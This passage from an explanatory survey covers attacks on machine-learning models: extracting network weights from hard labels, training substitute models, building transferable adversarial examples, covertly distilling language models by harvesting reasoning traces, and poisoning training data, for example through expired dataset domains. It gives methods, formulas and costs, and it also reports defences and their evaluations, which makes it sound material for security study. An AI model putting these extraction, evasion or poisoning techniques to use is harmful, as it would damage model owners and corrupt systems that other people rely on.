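In the three-class example, the neuron's weights point in the direction (1, 0). At (2, 1), the normals are (0, 1) on the left and (1, 1) on the right, and the cosines of their angles with (1, 0) are 0 and 0.71. At (2, −1), the normals are (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with cosines of 0 and −0.71. The squared cosine is larger on the right at both points, which suggests that the neuron is on when x1 is above 2. In a large network, the other neurons add noise, so the method corrects for their influence and averages over many points. The theory predicted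 that about 45 points per neuron would be enough.

With 50 points per neuron, this method found 506 of 510 signs in a network trained on MNIST, and a further check corrected the other four. The walking method got 337 right with the same points, though it normally uses between 100 and 1,000. For this comparison, both methods received exact weights for the earlier layers.

The complete attack had to do without such help. Its targets were four trained networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons.

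| Training data | Hidden layers | Intersection points collected at the start | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. Once the attacker had collected the intersection points, recovering the weights up to sign took 25 seconds to 66 minutes per network.

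The attack used nearly all its queries to collect the initial intersection points, at about 265,000 queries per point. The deeper networks needed far more queries mainly because the attack collected 20 times as many points. For the four-layer networks, which have only 13,546 parameters, the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter, compared with one per parameter for a logistic regression that returns probabilities.

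Most of the new difficulties were in the deeper layers, where the grouping test produced false neurons. Creases caused by a later layer can lie in a common plane and be mistaken for a neuron of the current layer. To catch these, Ito and colleagues predicted where the supposed neuron's activation boundary should cross the decision boundary elsewhere, and checked whether the decision boundary bent there. Creases that lie in the same flat piece of the decision boundary can also be mistaken for a neuron. They caught these by comparing each supposed neuron's weights with the normals they had already measured. Some real neurons had missing weights because a neuron in the previous layer was rarely or never on at their intersection points. In those cases, the attack searched for better points or used cross-layer extraction.

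The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise per network, not from pictures of digits or clothes, so they are weak evidence of how well the copy would imitate the original in normal use. The recovered weights are stronger evidence. When each hidden neuron's weights were scaled to length 1, the largest error in any neuron's weights was below 0.00001.

### Faster grouping, better signs and unknown architectures

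Carlini and colleagues had not counted the computation needed for some steps, including grouping the intersection points by neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up grouping in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* by computing a vector for each point that is almost parallel to the neuron's weights. Two points belong to the same neuron if their vectors are nearly parallel, which a single vector multiplication can check. Grouping 2,000 points took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

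For a network with the same layer sizes as the CIFAR-10 one, they recovered the first layer from 100,000 points in 6.4 hours. They estimated that the original grouping method would have taken about 94 years. Carlini and colleagues had expected weeks for a million points, but such estimates depend heavily on the hardware and the program. The new experiment still used the network's own gradients to find the points. In the second layer, they recovered 238 of 256 neurons.

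Signs can be a worse bottleneck than grouping, because a single wrong sign spoils the recovery of the next layer. An attacker can guess uncertain signs and test each guess on the next layer, but every uncertain neuron doubles the number of combinations. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that walking along the boundary gave the right sign in only 52% to 57% of votes on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers. Combining it with another technique still recovered only 469 of 512 signs, and finding the rest could have taken 2^52 guesses.

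Their own method, like the one that Ito and colleagues published in the same month, compares the normals on the two sides of each intersection point. Combined with the same additional technique, it recovered all 512 signs. They assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and they estimated that the attack on this network would take about 2^31 queries but did not make them. Still, the result is more convincing because two groups independently found that the two normals indicate the sign better than the walks do.

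Chen and colleagues also extended the attack to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of the image. Intersection points from different neurons therefore all contain information about the same kernel, and the attacker can combine them. Many of these networks use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. This adds bends to the boundary where a different output becomes the largest, and the attack uses these bends too. It recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small network for reading digits, in 12.7 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. Earlier hard-label attacks on convolutional networks had worked only with average pooling.

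All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract convolutional layers without this knowledge. A neuron whose input is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has nonzero weights only for those pixels, so the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights shows the kernel size. The spacing between the patches of different neurons shows how far the kernel moves at each step. The method recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, from both hard labels and raw scores.

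For fully connected networks, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. The attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer and tries to recover the next one. If the guess is three too high, the recovered weights end in three zeros. This attack needs raw scores. With hard labels, an attacker could instead count the groups of intersection points, as Carlini and colleagues suggest in the later version of their paper. Shen and colleagues knew of no complete attack on a deep network that had done this. Keeping the architecture secret therefore offers some protection, though probably not for long.

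### How deployed models differ from the targets

The attacks assume that the service accepts any real numbers as input. An ordinary image format allows only 256 brightness levels per pixel, so a binary search along a single pixel ends after eight steps. The attacks need to locate the boundary far more precisely, because they measure normals by taking tiny steps within one flat piece. They also use inputs outside the range of real pixel values. Carlini and colleagues drew the points for their sign tests from values between −5 and 5, although their network was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would therefore prevent the attacks in their present form.

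The model's numerical precision also affects the attack. The experiments used 64-bit numbers, but many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. Rounding turns a clean bend into a series of small steps, so the attacker has to tell real bends from rounding errors. Ito and colleagues had warned in their first paper that numerical errors accumulate from layer to layer, and their complete attack succeeded only with very narrow layers. Many modern networks, including most large language models, also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their boundaries have no sharp bends for the attacker to find.

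The number of queries is another obstacle. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, copying one of the four-layer networks would cost about $2.7 million and one of the six-layer networks about $53 million. Both networks are tiny by current standards, and anyone could train a similar one on the same public data in minutes. A provider could also easily notice billions of queries clustered around the same boundary. An attacker who only wants a model that behaves similarly can usually train an approximate copy with far fewer queries.

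Exact recovery is more realistic for a small network inside a device that the attacker owns, particularly if the network's inputs are real-valued measurements. The attacker pays no fees, and nobody monitors the queries. At 10,000 answers per second, the 5.3 billion queries for a four-layer network would take about six days, and the 106 billion for a six-layer network would take about four months.

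## Substitute models, evasion and distillation

The attacker's purpose determines whether an approximate copy, trained on the original's answers, is good enough. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019). A functionally equivalent copy, the aim of the attacks on ReLU networks, gives the same output as the original on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original on realistic inputs, including the original's mistakes. A copy with high task accuracy gives correct answers, whether or not the original does.

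Suppose the original labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the copy labels 950 correctly. If the copy's 50 errors all fall on pictures that the original gets right, the two models disagree on those 50 and on the 200 that only the copy gets right, or 250 in total. The copy has an accuracy of 95% and a fidelity of 75%. It would suit an attacker who wants to sell a rival service, but it would be less useful for rehearsing an attack on the original, because it labels a quarter of the pictures differently.

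Jagielski and colleagues copied a network with several million parameters that its owners had trained on a billion images. They used its answers to cut their own model's error rate by 10%, but the copy did not reach perfect fidelity. Training starts from random weights, and even if the attacker fixes every random choice, graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which creates tiny rounding differences that grow as training continues. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all of the original's training data and settings.

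### Training a substitute

An attacker trains a substitute model G by gradient descent, like any other network, but uses the original model F's answers in place of the correct labels. The attacker sends inputs x_i to F and minimises the sum of the loss L(G(x_i), F(x_i)) over all i. If F reads a stop sign as "speed limit", G therefore learns to do the same.

Queries near the boundary improve the substitute more than queries that the original classifies with high confidence. In the two-input model, suppose the attacker knows that (1, 1) is negative and (4, 4) is positive. Many lines could separate these points. Almost all plausible ones put (5, 5) on the positive side, so querying it rules out very few of them. Querying (2, 2) rules out many, because some of the lines put it on the positive side and others on the negative side.

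The size of the training steps shows the same effect. For a positive example, it is proportional to 1 − p. A substitute that already resembles the original gives (2, 2) a lower p than (4, 4), so training on (2, 2) shifts its bias about 21 times as far.

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, built an attack on this principle that needs none of the original model's training data. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies a set of inputs and keeps the variants about which the model is least confident. The attack needed 10 to 600 times fewer queries than earlier methods, and its copies were more accurate and had decision boundaries closer to the original's. On average, 82% of adversarial examples computed on a copy also worked on the original, compared with 60% for earlier methods.

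Boundary points can also distort a substitute if the attacker trains on them in the usual way. For example, a bank's counterfactual explanation lies almost exactly on the boundary. If the attacker labels it "accepted", training pushes the substitute's predicted probability of acceptance towards 1, which moves the substitute's boundary past the point and into the region that the bank rejects. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) uses a loss that stops pushing the probability up once the substitute puts the point on the accepted side.

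Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, raise a broader objection to attacks that concentrate on choosing better queries. They argue that standard training methods are designed to produce a model that performs a task well, which is a different goal from copying another model closely. They therefore change the training process to bring the copy closer to the original.

### Evading a model through its labels

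Like Lowd and Meek's spammer, an attacker who only wants to get one picture past a classifier does not need a copy of the model. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only hard labels. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and takes small random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer to the picture the attacker wants to disguise and still produce the wrong label. The image gradually moves along the boundary towards that picture, but the attack rejects many steps, which yield little information.

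*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) uses the rejected steps too. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker takes B small steps of length δ in random directions u_1 to u_B, each a vector of length 1. Let φ be +1 if the resulting input gets the label the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. The estimate of the direction that leads most quickly into the wrong-label region is

g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

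A step that lands in the wrong-label region counts as it is, and a step that lands outside it counts with its direction reversed, so both contribute a component that points into the region. The sideways components tend to cancel out because they are equally likely to point either way.

In the two-input model, suppose the attacker wants to disguise (2, 2), which is positive, and starts from the negative point (3, 0). A binary search between them finds the boundary at (2.4, 1.2), which is 0.89 units from (2, 2). From there, small steps right and up give "positive", and small steps left and down give "negative". The average direction towards "negative" is (−0.5, −0.5). The direction at right angles to the line is (−0.6, −0.8), so the estimate is off by 8 degrees. The attacker jumps one unit in the estimated direction, to (1.69, 0.49), then searches back towards (2, 2) and finds the boundary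 at (1.91, 1.57). This point is 0.44 units from (2, 2), and the shortest possible distance is 0.4. With a curved boundary, the attacker repeats the round many times.

Images have many more dimensions, so the estimate is much rougher. If the boundary is locally flat, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)), where d is the number of inputs and B is the number of random steps. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, the cosine is about 0.14 after 100 steps and 0.71 after 5,000. Even 0.14 is ten times the cosine for a typical single random step.

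By 2025, according to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. One defence looks for the long series of almost identical inputs that these attacks send. It works well against attackers who don't adapt to it. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks* (2023), however, Feng, Hooda and colleagues adapted standard attacks to several such defences and raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. A provider should therefore test a detector against attackers who know about it.

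### Why adversarial examples transfer

Monitoring queries does not protect a model against an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute and sends the original only the finished picture. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute on 6,400 answers from an online service. The service then misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples they had computed on the substitute.

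An adversarial example transfers when the two models' boundaries are similar near the input. Suppose the attacker's substitute for the two-input model has the score 0.9·x1 + x2 − 3.2, whose weights are clearly wrong. The attacker moves the point 0.5 units at right angles to the substitute's boundary, from (2, 2) to (1.67, 1.63). The substitute's score there is −0.07 and the original's is −0.12, so both models now classify the point as negative.

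If the original model's boundary is flat and lies a distance D from the picture, the attacker must move the picture a distance of D/c to cross it, where c is the cosine of the angle between the attacker's direction and the shortest path to the boundary. In the example, c is 0.996, so the substitute's errors add only about 0.4% to the shortest distance. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would need to move the picture twice the shortest distance. In a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the attacker would typically need to move it about 70 times the shortest distance, which is why ordinary noise rarely fools a classifier that a transferred example fools easily.

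*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an influential explanation of why separately trained networks have similar boundaries. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label, and different networks learn many of the same ones. To test this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures so that a network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then labelled the pictures with those classes. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

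A substitute also has the advantage of picking up some of the original's mistakes, because it learns from the original's answers. For evasion, fidelity to the original matters more than accuracy. When Jagielski and colleagues computed a functionally equivalent copy instead of training one, the copy agreed with the original on every transferred adversarial example.

### Copying a language model

Copying a language model usually means distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each choice is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so a 500-token answer gives the student 500 labels, whereas an image classifier gives only one label per picture.

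A student can also learn from these labels how often the teacher uses each word, without ever seeing a score, at least for prompts similar to those in its training data. Suppose the teacher continues a prompt with "stop" 70% of the time and "slow" 30% of the time. Over many samples, a student that gives "stop" probability p and "slow" probability 1 − p has an average loss of −0.7·ln p − 0.3·ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7, the teacher's own frequency.

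Developers regularly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, the student model's developer has access only to the teacher model's outputs, and often obtains them covertly and against the terms of service.

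Distillers most want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The trace for a hard programming problem shows the student model how to reach the solution, which it can't easily learn from the answer alone. Many companies now hide traces from users, partly for this reason.

The benefit of training a student model on its teacher's exact reasoning traces is less clear than efforts to protect those traces suggest. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes training two copies of the same student on programming and defensive security tasks. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users see, including summaries of the reasoning. As OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports, the student with the exact traces usually did better at first. After further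 training by reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of hacking skills.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying the company's Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The requests concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gives a developer a reward signal for training its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its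 traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. These are reasonable grounds for attribution, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named the same three developers plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), they said the six had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

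The advisory also describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted. This is a much stronger claim than saying the companies sent millions of requests, because the number of requests does not show how much they contributed to the resulting models.

On September 30, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company saw the first signs in early July. On July 24 and 25, it recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. It later linked more than 15,000 users to related activity, which it said it had stopped by July 28. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in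 distillation attack*. OpenAI also did not say how many of the attempts had succeeded.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

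Comparing the models' outputs has not settled whether distillation took place. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers gave several open-weight models 90 questions. When they also supplied the first few words of a proprietary model's reasoning, Kimi K3 in particular continued in a strikingly similar way. A DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, showed no such similarity to Claude's reasoning. The researchers said their results could not establish that distillation caused the similarity. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar data, which may include text that other people generated with the proprietary model.

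Critics have also questioned whether the accusers are in a position to complain. The American companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and, as CyberScoop noted in its report on the advisory, face lawsuits over it. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* made the same point with some sarcasm when Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not answer the separate complaint about fraudulent accounts, which would break a provider's rules however the provider had trained its own models.

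Some in the American industry oppose restrictions on distillation. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it as an important principle of open-source development and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. In a Lawfare commentary, Sokhansanj urged policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they regulate it.

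### Making distillation more expensive

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. It does not include final answers, which customers need to see and distillers can still collect. It also can't be compared directly with February's 16 million exchanges, because it counts tokens rather than whole exchanges.

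The safeguards keep reasoning data from moving between accounts, and a two-stage classifier blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it. Anthropic put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 wrongly blocked requests out of ten million legitimate ones. Since September 24, the company has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that honest customers can be charged too. Anthropic measured these results itself and does not know how long the safeguards will hold against new techniques.

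OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected number of attempts per recovered trace would rise from about two to 500. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Distillation requires many traces, so defences that occasionally fail can still make it uneconomical, but a defence against a single dangerous answer must be more reliable.

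Another approach is to let the student model have the data but make it less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting reasoning traces before the service returns them. Anthropic has said it is also developing ways to make outputs less effective for distillation without making them worse for customers. These aims conflict to some extent, because an explanation that helps a person understand a solution is also good training material.

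### How distillation differs from reconstructing a boundary

Some writers treat distillation and model extraction as synonyms. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, writes that distillation attacks are "also known as model extraction attacks". That is correct if model extraction includes copying a model's behaviour, but distillation does not reconstruct a decision boundary in the way that the attacks on classifiers do.

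Those attacks search for places where the answer changes. Distillers mostly ask for good answers to typical tasks, which are closer to the queries that the model answers confidently and that Biton Dor and Mirsky set out to avoid. Prompts also consist of separate tokens, with no midpoint between two words, so an attacker who can send only text cannot run a binary search between two prompts or measure the slope of a boundary with tiny steps.

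The student's parameters need not resemble the teacher's. The student may have a different size and architecture, and it has usually been trained extensively before distillation. Recovering the teacher's parameters takes a different kind of attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They relied on detailed score information that the service provided at the time and did not recover the other layers.

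Distillation mainly pursues task accuracy, one of the aims that Jagielski and colleagues distinguish, and usually achieves it only in part. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports on an April 2026 memorandum in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones for less.

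This combination of high accuracy and low fidelity makes distillation a safety concern. A student trained on a million successful programming answers may learn to program well even if none of those examples show the teacher refusing to write malware. The two models may be hard to tell apart on ordinary programming tasks, but the student may comply with a malware request that the teacher refuses. Anthropic considers such students unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, although their developers can add new ones.

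## How poisoned training data moves the boundary

Unlike extraction and adversarial examples, data poisoning changes the model. A simple classifier shows how far a few bad training examples can move the decision boundary.

### Five points out of 205

For example, a classifier might sort single numbers into a lower and an upper class. The developers have 100 training examples of each, with means of 0 and 10, and they put the threshold halfway between the means, at 5. An attacker adds five examples with the value 50 and the label "lower". The lower class now has 105 examples and a mean of 250/105, or 2.38, so the threshold moves to 6.19. The classifier now puts an input of 6 in the lower class instead of the upper one, although the attacker did not change any of the original 200 examples.

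The further away a poisoned example lies, the more it moves the mean. A single example at 250 would move the threshold to 6.24, slightly further than the five at 50.

The developers can limit this by clipping, here by replacing every value above 15 with 15. The five poisoned examples then raise the mean of the lower class only to 0.71 and the threshold to 5.36, so the input of 6 keeps its class. The attacker would need 16 poisoned examples instead of five to change it.

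The median limits the damage even more. If the 100 lower values are evenly spaced between −5 and 5, the five poisoned examples move their median from 0 to 0.25, whether they lie at 50 or at 5 million. If the median replaces the mean for the lower class, the threshold moves to 5.13. Robust statistics is the study of estimates like this, which a small share of bad data cannot move far. Clipping and the median both limit the influence of each example, so the attacker has to control more of the data, but neither method keeps poisoned examples out.

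Clipping works well here because a value of 50 is obviously out of place. It can miss a poisoned photograph, because every pixel may have an ordinary brightness.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The attacker in this example can work out the effect of any poison in advance, because the threshold has a simple formula. In general, poisoning consists of two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write them as follows. The attacker adds a change Δ_i to each training input x_i, and the developers, who don't know this, train the model F on the result. Training gives them the parameters

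θ(Δ) = the θ that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(F(x_i + Δ_i, θ), y_i)

where N is the number of training examples and y_i are their labels. The attacker chooses the changes so as to minimise

L(F(x_t, θ(Δ)), y_adv)

where x_t is an input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong and y_adv is the label that the attacker wants it to receive. Most of the Δ_i are zero because the attacker controls only a few examples, and the rest must be small enough to escape notice.

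In the second formula, the attacker's changes to the data matter only through their effect on the trained model. The attacker therefore has to train a model to test each set of changes. Working out how to improve the changes would require tracing their effect back through every step of training, which is intractable for a deep network. The attacker also doesn't know which random weights the developers will start from, so the poison has to work for many possible training runs.

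For some simpler models, the attacker can calculate exactly how a poisoned example moves the boundary. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes, with a penalty for points that fall on the wrong side. Only points on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side determine the boundary, which shifts smoothly when one of them moves. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) derived a formula for how this shift changes the model's loss on a separate set of examples. Their attack copies a training example, gives it the wrong label, and moves it step by step in the direction that raises this loss fastest.

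Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The wrong label alone caused some of the increase, but altering the image raised the error much further. In one run, the bottom of a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. One image made up about 1% of these small training sets, and the results varied a lot between runs. The experiments also assumed a worst case in which the attacker knew all the training data.

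For deep networks, attackers have to approximate. One method, MetaPoison, simulates only a couple of training steps and traces the poison's effect back through them. It repeats this for 24 models at different stages of training so that the poison does not depend on one run. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as about 8,900 ordinary passes through the training data for CIFAR-10, and that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Methods that need less computation replace the attacker's problem with one that involves no simulated training.

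### Lowering accuracy or changing one answer

The attack on support vector machines lowers the model's overall accuracy. Developers who check accuracy on data they trust will probably notice such an attack, though they may not be able to repair the damage. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite an earlier result in which changing 3% of the training set cut accuracy by 11% despite strong defences.

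A targeted attack is meant to change the model's answer to one chosen input and leave its other answers alone. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email, so it can't turn it into an adversarial example or add the trigger a backdoor needs. But it can send emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. This attack doesn't require altering the target input, but the attacker has to choose that input before training.

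The obvious targeted attack is to put the target itself into the training data with the wrong label, which a network with enough parameters will memorise. The attack fails if somebody checks the labels, so researchers turned to clean-label poisoning, where every poisoned example has a label that looks correct.

### Poisons with correct labels

Shafahi and colleagues exploited the difference between what a picture looks like and how a network represents it. The last layer of a classifier does not receive pixels. It receives a list of features, which the earlier layers compute, and draws a flat boundary between them. Let f(x) be the features of a picture x. The attacker picks a target t, say a fish, and a base picture b from the class that the target should end up in, say a dog, and then looks for the picture x that minimises

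‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

In this method, called a feature collision, the first term pulls the picture's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog. The factor β sets the balance between them.

Such collisions exist because features respond strongly to some changes and weakly to others. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and has a single feature, 10·x1 + 0.1·x2. The feature is 0 at the base (0, 0) and 5 at the target (0, 50). It is also 5 at the point (0.5, 0), which is half a unit from the base and about 50 units from the target.

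A person who sees the poisoned picture will correctly label it "dog". Training then moves the last layer's boundary to put this picture on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, using 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. Adding one poisoned picture changed the network's classification of the target picture in all 1,099 trials. It rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

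When the researchers retrained all the layers, the attack failed with a single poisoned picture. The early layers learned to tell the poisoned picture from the target, and its features moved back among those of its own class. To prevent this, they overlaid a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, on each of 50 different base pictures. This made a network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In these experiments, the early layers changed so that the target's features crossed the last layer's boundary, which itself hardly moved. To someone who sees only pictures and labels, this looks the same as moving the boundary.

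Feature collision depends on the attacker knowing how the victim's network computes its features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the attack as reliable when the attacker knows the model. The paper tries to use several networks at once to extend the attack to networks the attacker hasn't seen.

Geiping and colleagues attacked networks that developers train from scratch. In their method, gradient matching, the attacker first computes the step that training would take if the target were in the data with the wrong label. The attacker then alters the poisoned pictures until their combined step points in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two steps.

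An attacker can move the boundary even with correctly labelled points, as in the two-input model with the score 0.75·x1 + x2 − 3. Training on the point (2, 2) with the wrong label "negative" lowers the two weights and the bias in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1. Training on (1, 1), which really is negative, lowers them in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1. The cosine between these directions is 0.96, and five copies of (1, 1) change the parameters about as much as one mislabelled copy of (2, 2).

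The attacker needs only one trained network to compute the poison, and poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training pictures, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A network trained from scratch on the poisoned data gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with changes of up to 32 levels, to Google's automated training service without knowing anything about its models. The resulting model ranked the attacker's label first in one run out of five.

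Later evaluations were hard on the earlier attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark in 2020, in which the attacker may alter 1% of CIFAR-10 by at most 8 brightness levels. Geiping and colleagues report these success rates for networks trained from scratch:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gradient matching, poison computed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
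| Gradient matching, poison computed on two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The comparison is a little unfair to feature collision, because Shafahi and colleagues designed it mainly for networks whose early layers barely change. But it shows how much a success rate depends on the set-up. Even gradient matching's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% in one test when the developers randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored their pictures during training, which is standard practice. It recovered to 91% once the attacker allowed for this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reasonably concludes that the threat remains, because some attacks still succeed and attackers can adapt.

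Some defences filter out suspicious training pictures. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours in feature space. A picture labelled "frog" is suspicious if its neighbours are mostly aeroplanes. Feature collision produces such pictures, but Geiping and colleagues found that pictures poisoned by gradient matching were spread out among the clean ones, so filters did hardly better than guessing.

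They had more success with differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example can influence the model much. This is the same idea as clipping the values at 15, but here it greatly reduced accuracy. Bringing the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### How poison reaches a dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker's examples end up in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could make sure of that.

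Large image collections such as LAION-400M usually consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains decides which pictures later users receive from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

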